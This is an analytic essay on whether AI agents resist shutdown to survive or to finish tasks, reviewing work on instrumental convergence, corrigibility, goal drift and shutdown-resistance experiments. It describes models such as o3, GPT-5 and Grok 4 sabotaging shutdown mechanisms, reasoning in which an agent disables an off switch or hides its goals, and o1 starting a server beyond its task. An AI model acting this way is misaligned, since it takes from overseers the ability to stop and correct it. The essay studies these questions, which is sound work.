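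Even a clean result can have more than one explanation. The same paper discusses patients who keep responding for devalued outcomes and who also know less about which response earns which outcome. Researchers disagree about whether these patients have unusually strong habits or unusually weak goal-directed control. An AI agent that keeps filing might likewise have a habit, or it might not have connected the archive's deletions with its own reports. The experimenter should ask the agent whether it has made the connection, or test separately whether it can. The paper also warns that devaluation tasks are simple enough for a system to solve in many ways, so behaviour alone does little to narrow down the explanation. The paper therefore relies on interventions, which are easier to carry out on a model than on a patient.

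### A proposed detector for terminal continuation

Nobody appears to have tried this pair of tests on a language model to find out whether it values continuing to run. Christopher Altman's 2026 preprint, *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, introduces a different method, the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol (UCIP), which it claims can separate terminal from instrumental continuation. It reports 100% accuracy on simple simulated agents.

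The agents move on a 10 by 10 grid with a goal square and a trap that shuts them down. One kind (B above) maximises the time it stays alive. The other (C) maximises its task reward, and staying alive is only a means to that. Altman recorded 30 runs of each kind. Each run has 100 steps, and each step is recorded as seven numbers: the agent's two coordinates, its action, its reward, a safety signal, its closeness to the goal and whether it is alive.

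A quantum Boltzmann machine, a program that uses the mathematics of quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer, then encodes these records. It has eight hidden units, whose joint state depends on the seven numbers. Altman splits these units into two groups of four and computes the von Neumann entropy of one group, which measures how uncertain its state is. He hypothesizes that a terminal value on staying alive links the two groups more closely and so raises this entropy.

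In the main experiment, average entropy was 0.381 higher for the survival agents than for the task agents. The full protocol also requires a run to pass three other thresholds, including one for how stable the encoding is over time, and uses two filters to reject agents that merely move in cycles. When Altman mixed the two objectives in eleven proportions, average entropy rose with the weight on survival (a correlation of 0.934). But runs with different weights overlapped heavily. The average rose from 0.60 with no weight on survival to 0.84 with full weight, while the standard deviation within each group was between 0.25 and 0.43.

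The size of the gap varies a great deal across the paper's own experiments.

| Experiment | Entropy gap, survival minus task agents |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.381 |
| Later rerun with nominally the same settings | 0.577 |
| Comparison with other encoders | 0.241 |
| Test of different numbers of hidden units (eight units) | 0.038 |
| Test of different grid sizes, 10 × 10 | 0.863 |
| Same test, 20 × 20 | 0.232 |
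| Same test, 50 × 50 | 0.0025 |
| A one-dimensional corridor, without retraining | −0.035 |

Altman reports these discrepancies and attributes some to differences in sample size and training time. In his tests, the protocol also wrongly flagged between 40% and 75% of the agents built to mimic survival agents, and 40% of another set of control agents whose behaviour was highly random. He concludes that the protocol isn't ready for use outside the conditions he tested.

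UCIP also has deeper problems. Its stated purpose is to distinguish agents whose behaviour looks the same by examining the "latent structure" beneath that behaviour. But the structure is in Altman's encoder, not in the agents, and the encoder's only input is a record of behaviour. If a survival agent and a task agent produced identical records, the protocol would have to give them identical scores. Where it succeeds, the two kinds of agent must already have moved about the grid differently, as one would expect when one is heading for a goal square and the other has no use for it.

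The entropy also doesn't seem to measure what the hypothesis is about. For a given input *v*, the paper defines the energy of the hidden units as

*H*(*v*) = −Σ *a<sub>j</sub>*(*v*) *h<sub>j</sub>* − Γ Σ *σ<sub>j</sub><sup>x</sup>*,

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is the push that unit *j* receives from the input, *h<sub>j</sub>* is the state of that unit, and the second sum adds a fixed quantum term for each unit. Every term involves a single hidden unit, and none links one unit to another. The joint state is therefore just eight independent states side by side, with no entanglement and no correlation between the two groups. The entropy of one group is the sum of the entropies of its four units, and each unit's entropy is higher the less the input pushes it. With Altman's settings, a unit with no push contributes about 0.58 and a unit with a push of 2 about 0.08. If the code follows the published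 formula, a high score means that the input pushes those four units weakly, and says nothing about how closely the agent's concern for survival is bound up with the rest of it.

Altman's claim that only the quantum encoder can separate the agents is also doubtful. He reports an AUC of 0.000 for the classical version of the machine. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survival run scores higher than a randomly chosen task run, so 0.5 means no separation. An AUC of 0 means that every survival run scored lower than every task run, so the classical machine separated the two groups perfectly, but in the opposite direction.

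The grid agents would still be good subjects for a more direct test, because their objectives are known. An experimenter could offer them an exit that takes away their last few steps and returns them to a fresh grid for ten times as long. The survival agents should take the exit wherever the goal square is, while the task agents should take it only when it helps them reach the goal. It would also help to include an agent that has no objective but never enters the trap, since the protocol's controls include random, cyclic and mimicking agents but none that stays alive purely out of habit.

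## Can training turn a habit of persisting into a goal?

Altman knew his grid agents' objectives because he had set them himself. Developers don't set a language model's objectives so directly. They reward certain results, and training strengthens whatever dispositions led to those results. Rewarding a model for finishing long tasks might give it only a habit of not quitting, or it might give it a goal that it keeps working to reach.

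### The argument from long tasks

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that training can produce a goal in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. He replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two were more or less the same fact.

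On a long task, an agent's plans will go wrong, because the world is too complicated to foresee. An agent that changed targets at every setback wouldn't reliably reach its original one, so an agent that succeeds must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and he makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: we wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

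Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target doesn't have to be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. For a long time those wants also produced descendants, but the invention of birth control showed that descendants had never quite been the target. An AI system could likewise do well in training by pursuing a mix of things that merely correlate with what its developers reward. If so, they would have built something very good at removing obstacles, which would include their attempt to shut it down.

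*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online material for Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the first claim more cautiously. Curing Alzheimer's disease might take only a few simple drug discoveries. Curing cancer seems more likely to need an AI system that persists and plans, and curing ageing more likely still. Companies will keep pushing towards harder problems, so their systems will become more driven even if nobody intends it. Soares and Yudkowsky also explain how a drive can survive training even when its aim differs slightly from what the training rewards. Natural selection favoured early humans who doggedly sought hot meals and sharper axes over those who lazed by the water, even though these aims were different from having descendants.

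Their example of a driven system is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a security exercise, o1 had to find a hidden piece of text on a server, but the server had failed to start. The model found a way to start the server and make it print the text. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems in general, not to break into computers, so the case suggests that such training makes a model look for other ways to finish a task when it is blocked. But the exercise had asked for the text, so the case is not evidence that o1 had a target of its own.

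### Who chooses the target?

In the discussion under Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system can be very good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If it works just as well towards Y when asked about Y instead, it has a general procedure for predicting what actions lead to, and whoever writes the prompt decides what it pursues. Christiano thinks that arguments about AI risk need a kind of wanting that people can't control or test for, and that Soares's definition also covers much less dangerous cases.

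Christiano expects more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that correlated with reward in training. But he ties this to general competence rather than to long tasks, and thinks each new language model provides some evidence about it.

Another commenter answered that whether a want exists is a separate question from whether people can control it, so control shouldn't be part of the definition. That seems right, but it means most of the danger depends on Soares's second claim. An agent wants things in his sense if it doggedly pursues whatever its user asks for, yet the user can change what it wants by asking for something else.

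Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, questioned whether an agent needs long-term goals to succeed at long-term tasks. Suppose an agent works on a six-month project, and in training a person reviews an hour of its work at a time and rewards it based on how promising the work looks. The agent might complete the project while aiming only for the next good rating, much as a company can carry out a ten-year plan with employees who are mostly trying to satisfy their bosses. Greenblatt conceded that this kind of training might reduce performance somewhat. Training on the final outcome also has a drawback, because developers have to wait for that outcome.

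*Push Your Agent* provides a newer example of persistence that is partly outside the model. In some of its settings, agents completed none of the tasks with a standard harness, but 25–50% with a harness that tracked the remaining work. A system can therefore get better at long tasks because ordinary software stores the target, without any change in the model's goals.

### Habits that work without a purpose in mind

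Yudkowsky himself warned against inferring a creature's goals from the process that shaped it, in a 2007 essay, "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers". The phrase in the title comes from evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. People like sugar and fat because their ancestors needed calories that were hard to find. They still like them where calories are plentiful and the excess is harmful, because evolution gave them the taste without an understanding of what it was for.

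Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button to reward an AI agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that had just led the agent to do so, such as a rule to pick up rubbish when it comes into view. The agent may later learn how the button works, but Turner sees no particular reason for it to seize the button, because training has strengthened its responses to rubbish and not any thoughts about the button.

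An agent that files reports could do its job with only such rules. If developers reward it for each filed report, training may strengthen the rule "when an upload fails, try another format". The agent would look persistent and file many reports, although it had no internal representation of the reward, or even of a report being in the archive.

None of this refutes Soares, who relies on the same facts about evolution. A taste for sugar is an adaptation, but people also pursue sugar in many ways, such as baking a cake or walking to the shop in the rain. Yudkowsky's and Turner's arguments rule out inferring "the agent wants X" from "training rewarded X", an inference Soares also rejects. They don't settle whether training makes the agent want something else instead.

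Whether training can turn a habit of persisting into a goal probably depends on how varied the obstacles are. Suppose an agent is trained to upload reports to an archive. If uploads fail in only ten ways, it can get by with ten learned responses. But if every job brings a new kind of failure, the agent has to work out how to get that particular report into the archive, which requires some representation of the result. It can get that representation from the user's request, though, and may have no use for it once the job is over.

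### Habit, skill or lasting goal

Training could give an agent a bare habit of not quitting, a general skill at getting past obstacles in whatever task it has, or a lasting goal of its own that it brings to every task. An agent might have more than one of these, but each would lead to different behaviour.

| What the experimenter does | Habit of not quitting | General skill | Lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
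| Adds an obstacle unlike any in training | The agent keeps going but gets nowhere | It finds a way round | It finds a way round if that serves its goal |
| Replaces the task halfway through | It is as slow to end the new task as the old one | It works towards the new result | It works towards the new result only as far as that serves its goal |
| Sets many unrelated tasks | It is slow to end all of them | The results match the requests | The same unrequested result keeps appearing |

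The unrelated tasks are the most informative. Suppose an agent files reports, books travel and repairs code, and on every job it also acquires storage space that nobody asked for. That could still be a habit, like routinely making backups. It would look much more like a goal if the agent switched to a different method each time someone blocked the last one, even when this delayed its work. Not finding this behavior would be weaker evidence that the agent has no such goal, because an agent with a lasting goal might hide it during a test.

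### Drives that switch off

An agent with a lasting goal needn't pursue it without limit. In a 2022 post, "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?", the blogger Nostalgebraist observed that writing on AI risk often assumes an AI system has a terminal goal that never changes and an outermost process that decides which of its abilities to use to reach that goal. Nostalgebraist called such a system a wrapper-mind, and pointed out that a system could be extremely good at achieving subgoals without having a wrapper. People carry out long projects without any obvious wrapper, and they often change their minds about what they want along the way.

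Some people therefore expect advanced agents to have several drives that take turns, as hunger and thirst do. Thirst makes a person look for water, sometimes with great determination, and goes away once she has drunk. This is homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target instead of maximizing it. But a drive can also be about future needs, and someone who wants never to be thirsty again could spend her life filling reservoirs. Such a drive switches off reliably only if it has a threshold, such as enough water for a week.

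In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep such balances. They ran each test ten times per model, for 100 steps each time, on two small models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At every step the model chose how much to consume, and random changes pushed the quantities up or down. Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to hold near a target of 100, but when they had two, both sometimes drove one far past its target.

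After 41 steps of one run with GPT-4o-mini, the two quantities were 4 and 1 above target. The model then began to overconsume the second, which ended 227 above. In another run, the second quantity ended 10,978 above its target of 100. A further test used two goods with diminishing returns, where the best policy is to collect some of each. Claude 3.5 Haiku collected both evenly at first, but from the eleventh step it took only the first good, and it finished with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second. A hint about the need for balance helped but didn't prevent such failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose show only selected runs in the paper and give no overall failure rates, but they released the raw data from every run, so readers can calculate those rates.

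They consider it possible that the models fall back on maximising because reinforcement learning favours it by default, in which case training would have produced an unbounded drive. Their other main suggestion is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions. The most extreme run fits copying better. GPT-4o-mini raised its consumption from 15 units a step to 325, almost always by exactly five at a time, and in the steps shown in the paper it still kept the other quantity within 10 of its target. A system maximising consumption would presumably have taken 325 as soon as it could. This looks more like continuing a number sequence. The models didn't strictly need to see their past actions to do the task, so hiding those actions would be a simple way to test the copying explanation.

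### Do agents keep the goals they are given?

If an agent can slip from keeping a balance into maximising, it might also slip from its assigned goal to another, which researchers call goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. For example, an agent might keep searching a topic after it has found the key information, or a checking agent might reject good answers because they are not certain to be right. This kind of drift can look like stubborn persistence, although the agent is no longer pursuing its original goal.

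Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, looked for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. The researchers gave each agent the goal of minimising carbon emissions, but told it to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to the emissions goal.

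Three of the four models, all from 2024, had trouble switching back, especially after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, but in the hardest condition it failed to sell many of those it already held. The models were generally worse at undoing old investments than at choosing new ones.

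An instrumental goal seems to have persisted in these runs, but not in the way Soares has in mind. The models' weights didn't change during a run, so whatever kept an agent pursuing profit had to be in its context or its portfolio. When Arike and colleagues emptied the context but left the portfolio alone, more time spent pursuing profit no longer led to more drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with random text, more random text made the models less likely to return to the task. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that explanation weren't statistically significant.

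Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time the goal was profit, and worried stakeholders sent messages pressing the agents to care about emissions. The newer models barely drifted over 30 steps. But Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a second simulation, where the agent set the order of the queue in an emergency room, most of the newer models recovered well, so inherited drift depends a good deal on the setting.

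One of their experiments comes close to replacing the task halfway through. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its standing instructions to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as one would expect of a general skill. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

For Claude, at least, this probably wasn't a lasting attachment to profit. In a separate test, Menon and colleagues gave the models standing instructions to maximise profit, followed at once by a user message asking for lower emissions. The same version of Claude that had pursued profit when its context was full of its own profitable trades now consistently followed the user, so the surrounding text seems to have determined its behaviour both times. The version that reasons before it answers mostly adopted the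 new goal in the first experiment too.

Menon and colleagues see a downside to resistance to drift. An agent that loses track of its goals would also have trouble keeping up a long deception, and they expect that steadier agents won't have that limitation.

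## Why might an agent with a finite task never stop?

An agent that holds on to its goal may keep working after achieving it. Agent C, whose only goal was to have the quarterly report in the archive, had nothing to gain by continuing once the report was there, because it knew for certain that it was there. A real agent has only evidence, such as a confirmation message or a file name in a folder, and that evidence can be misleading. If the agent tries to make success as probable as possible, and some doubt always remains, there is always more for it to do. It can therefore run forever even if nothing re-prompts it, its end marker isn't blocked, and no value is placed on running.

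### A million paperclips and one cauldron

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with a finite task may never stop because it can't be certain that it has finished. His stock example of a dangerous AI is one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, but he thinks that limiting the goal to exactly one million could also fail. After making a million, the AI would never put the chance that it had miscounted, or had false memories of making them, at zero. It may therefore always expect to do slightly better by continuing than by halting. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a group reading the book, makes the same point with ten paperclips.

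The guide lists this under "infrastructure profusion", where an AI puts most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. Even counting paperclips could take a lot of infrastructure, because a recount with the same camera can't reveal a fault in the camera. To reduce the remaining doubt, the AI would need a second camera, then better instruments, then some way to test its own memory.

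In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used an example from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Even with this seemingly modest goal, a broom that maximises its expected score will use any spare resources to raise a 99.9% chance of success a little higher. The score also leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as whether the workshop floods.

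### What another check is worth

Suppose the midnight agent has uploaded its report and thinks there is a 10% chance that something went wrong. Each time it checks and repairs any fault it finds, that chance falls to a tenth of what it was. Success is worth 1.

| Check | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
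| Third | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| Fourth | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

If checking carries no penalty, the agent never stops, because each check still adds some value. A penalty of 0.001 per check makes it stop after two, because all further checks combined, however many it made, would add less than 0.001.

Check number *k* adds only 0.9 × 0.1*ᵏ*, so even a small penalty per check ends the run quickly. With a penalty of 0.000001, a thousandth of the earlier one, the agent would make five checks, three more than before. With no penalty, it always gains by checking again. The penalty can easily be missing even when checks are expensive for someone else, because a score of 1 for a filed report and 0 otherwise doesn't include the user's computing bill.

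The calculation also assumes that the agent can fix any problem it finds, since looking at the archive doesn't by itself put the report there. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites a theorem by I. J. Good that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent could always ignore it. But the information has zero value if the archive has closed for good and the agent can't fix anything, so the agent would be indifferent between looking and not looking.

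Checks can also do damage. If each check had a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the file beyond repair, the agent would stop after three, even if checks had no other downside, because a fourth would be more likely to ruin the report than to save it.

The argument applies mainly to agents that maximise. Cohen and Levesque's agent can drop its goal once it believes it has succeeded, and 99% confidence might be enough for that belief, but a maximiser has no such threshold. Today's language-model agents usually do stop, so they don't all behave like Soares's broom. GPT-6 Astra's tendency to run broader tests than a change needs looks a bit like the broom's behaviour, but it could equally be a habit from training.

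### From one more check to the off switch

An agent that has been switched off can't make another check. Suppose each check lowers its utility by 0.001. If it is shut down before the first check, its expected utility is 0.9. If it keeps running and makes two checks, its expected utility is 0.999 minus 0.002, or 0.997. Shutdown would lower its expected utility by 0.097, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown by any means that would lower it by less than that.

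Suppose that trying to disable the off switch lowers expected value by 0.02, perhaps because the attempt might go wrong. The agent would try it before the first check but not after, when continuing is worth only another 0.008. After the second check, it would stop anyway. If checking had no downside, the value of continuing would never quite reach zero, so the agent would always disable the switch if doing so had no downside either.

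An agent with a finite task has less reason to avoid shutdown as the work nears completion. If the task is to file a report in an archive, this reason is strongest when the report hasn't been filed and nobody else will file it, because a shutdown would then prevent almost everything the agent values. An agent with an endless task, such as keeping the archive complete, may have a strong reason to avoid shutdown at any time.

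This is the reasoning behind Omohundro's drives, applied to a single report. As Chin explains, Omohundro's 2008 paper argued from microeconomics and used the example of a chess program, which can't win a game if someone switches it off halfway through. In 2012, Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, including self-preservation, because these would improve their chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence does little to restrict its final goals. Together, the two theses imply that a highly intelligent agent could care only about one report and still have a reason to protect itself.

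In their 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Soares and colleagues turned the argument into a design problem. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists four conditions that a corrigible agent meets. It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes. An agent that maximises the chance that a report gets filed could have a reason to violate all four. For example, if its shutdown button broke before the report was finished, repairing the button would make an early shutdown more likely.

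Elliott Thornley stated a related argument as a theorem in 2024. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. He makes six assumptions, most of them standard principles of consistent choice. The least familiar is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

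### Do most goals favour staying on?

Thornley's theorem does not establish how many agents would prefer to stay on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) approached that question by counting reward functions, which assign a reward to each state of the world.

In a small example, an agent can go to any of three rooms and stay there forever, or enter an off state that it can't leave. The four places give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step, in some order. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, so it goes to the place with the reward of 4. That place is the off state in only six of the 24 possible arrangements, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 rooms, the off state would have the highest reward in only 1% of arrangements.

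Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the rewards in any reward function are rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the rearrangements favour ending up somewhere other than a given dead end as favour the dead end. In Pac-Man, their example, touching a ghost freezes the game in a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real score.

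The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, an agent that can always observe its current state, and a policy that is optimal for its reward function. The result on shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that developers try to choose good reward functions. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. The further claim that such agents would gather resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

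The assumption that the agent knows its state rules out the doubt that the paperclip argument depends on. Without that doubt, an agent that values only the report is in Agent C's position and loses nothing by shutting down once the report is filed. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent would resist shutdown after finishing its work. It would do so only if it had some remaining doubt or a further goal. Before the work is finished, the agent has an obvious reason to keep running, and no theorem is needed to show this.

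In a second paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to using such counts to predict what agents do. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. In the small example, a Dreamland with ten states would contain the highest reward in 10 of 13 arrangements. If counting predicts what agents do, developers could solve the problem by adding a Dreamland. But the number of states is a poor guide to an agent's choices if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being off.

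In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar counted only reward functions that produce the right behaviour in training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any of these, and described situations outside training in which most of them favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that this assumes training teaches an agent nothing about new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either.

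These are good objections to predicting an agent's behaviour from a count of possible goals, but they are much weaker when the goal is known. If an agent really maximises the chance of filing one report, we don't need to ask what most reward functions would favour.

### How strong is the motive?

Even if most goals give an agent some reason to stay on, the reason could be weak. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that give it more options later. These are only tendencies, and Gallow said in an online discussion that he had no idea which would prevail in a particular decision.

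*The Veto Variable* replies that its argument needs only the last two of these biases. The bias towards having more choices later counts against shutdown because shutdown leaves the agent with no choices. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that the critics' arguments change what defenders of instrumental convergence need to show with evidence but don't remove the safety concern.

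Tarsney's analysis supports the case for survival but also limits it. He measures an agent's power by the range of prospects it can choose from. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which gives it roughly the same prospects as being destroyed, and it has other options too. Survival is therefore at least as good as destruction for any goal, and better for many, when the agent doesn't have to give anything up to survive. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then predict every choice without some information about the agent's goals. For example, an agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants the ability to bring about the few good ones.

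Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would badly set back their goals. After two checks, the midnight agent is already 99.9% sure of success, so even complete control of the world could raise its chances by only 0.1 percentage points. An attempt to gain that control wouldn't be worth making if it had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the report. People who noticed the attempt would probably shut the agent down and might delete its work. Taking over just to do more checking therefore seems unwise for an agent of ordinary ability. The argument is less reassuring about an agent capable enough to take control at almost no risk, which is the kind Bostrom had in mind.

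An agent also won't necessarily do everything that would help it achieve a goal. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent with several goals might accept shutdown even though staying on would serve one of them.

Thorstad makes a related point about Thornley's theorem, using his dog as an example. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem covers what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request gives the agent new information, including that people may have seen a danger it has missed, and an agent that cares about their wishes has a reason to comply. To Agent C, which values only the report, the same request is only a warning that it may soon lose its chance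 to finish. So Thorstad's reply works for agents with broader values, and how widely it applies depends largely on whether training produces such agents.

He thinks language models show enough moral understanding to make extreme cases unlikely. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do many steps into a real task.

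In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an answer to the more basic question of what it means to promote a goal. The paper examines accounts based on probability and on fit. The residual-doubt argument relies on probability, since the third check matters to the agent only because it raises the chance of success by 0.0009.

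### The timing problem

Omohundro's list of drives includes preserving one's goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require this. Under means-end reasoning, an agent should take the means to the goals it has. If the midnight agent abandons its goal of filing the report, it isn't neglecting the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal.

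This doesn't remove the reason to avoid shutdown. An agent that loses power halfway through an upload still has its goal when it shuts down, and the shutdown stops it from achieving that goal. The timing problem applies more directly to the engineer's offer to edit Agent C's goal. If Southan and colleagues are right, C could accept the edit without being irrational.

One objection, which Southan quotes in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, is that AI systems may have preferences that protect themselves. The commenter writes such a preference as

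E[Σ *V*<sub>*t*₀</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*)],

the expected sum of the values of all future states *s<sub>t</sub>*, judged by the values *V* that the agent has now, at time *t*₀. Agent C's utility works in much the same way, since it depends on whether the report ends up in the archive and not on what C wants by then. C decides whether to accept the edit while it still has its old goal, and by that goal accepting is a bad choice if it makes filing less likely.

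Southan grants that an agent might have a reason not to acquire a goal that would lead it to cause an outcome it believes is wrong. But he points out that instrumental convergence is supposed to hold without such moral beliefs. The disagreement seems to depend on whether an agent judges the future by its present goals or by the goals it will have then. Judging by present goals favours preserving them, but someone has to show that an agent judges this way.

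### Which kind of persistence is more dangerous?

Suppose the midnight agent also emails its report to customers, and a fault makes it send the email again on every pass. If a re-prompt loop keeps it going, it may annoy thousands of people and run up a large bill. With more powerful tools, it could repeatedly delete records or make payments. The damage depends on what the agent can access and how soon someone notices. But the loop involves no plan to hide what is happening or prevent a shutdown, and the user can end it by closing the program.

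An agent that maximises the chance of finishing its task may do less harm than a bare loop on an ordinary night. If each check carries a small penalty, the agent files the report, checks it twice and stops. It becomes dangerous when someone tries to stop it early, because it may anticipate the shutdown, disable the timer or conceal what it is doing. It gets better at these as it becomes more capable, whereas greater capability gives a bare loop no reason to protect itself.

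Chin describes how the persistence that long projects require can become resistance to correction if the agent treats a shutdown order as one more obstacle. Even an agent that would be satisfied with a 95% chance of success, rather than maximising it, has a reason to avoid shutdown while its chance is at 50%.

A capable agent can have both a task goal and a built-in pressure not to stop, such as a loop that re-prompts it. The loop gives the agent new attempts after it would otherwise have run out of ideas, without lowering its score. If the task is still unfinished and the agent works out that the loop keeps restarting it, the agent has a reason to prevent the user from switching the loop off.

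## Do current models resist being stopped in order to survive or in order to finish?

In theory, an agent with an unfinished task has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it does not value continuing to run. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models act on that reason, mostly by giving a model a task and telling it partway through that it will be shut down.

### A shutdown between maths problems

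The best-known of these experiments come from Palisade Research, a US research group. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, running the same command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut down its machine. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got past the shutdown mechanism and answered further problems.

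Eight of the thirteen models interfered with the shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when given no instruction about how to respond, according to ScienceAlert. Thorstad puts the interference rate for the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) at between 88% and 95%. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always let the shutdown happen.

An instruction to allow the shutdown changed some models' behaviour a great deal. When the researchers put it in the user's message, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of trials. They also tried clearer and stronger wordings, and moved the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. These are the results for Grok 4:

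| Instruction about shutdown | Trials in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| Allow it | 72% |
| Allow it, even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, and put this above any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow it (in the system prompt) | 97% |

Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to carry more authority than a user's message. Neither a wish to survive nor a wish to finish would predict this. Perhaps an instruction next to the task reads more like a condition on the task, but that is only a guess.

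Another version of the experiment included a warning that the models would never run again after the shutdown. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* reports that the models resisted more often with this warning.

Palisade favours the explanation that the models have a drive to complete the task. When asked, some of the models answered that they had evaded the shutdown to finish the problems, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Petr Lebedev, a spokesman for Palisade, compared them to a robot fetching coffee, which looks both ways before crossing the road because it can't deliver the coffee if a car hits it.

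### What Gemini was trying to do

For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar set-up, ran each version 1,000 times, and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The model had to submit its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would prevent it from completing the task.

The researchers used a stricter standard than Palisade's, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was to run the command that would shut it down. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when it had no instruction about shutdown. In the other 93%, it often tried to submit its answers early or save its results rather than sabotage the shutdown, as a conscientious employee might do if the building were about to close.

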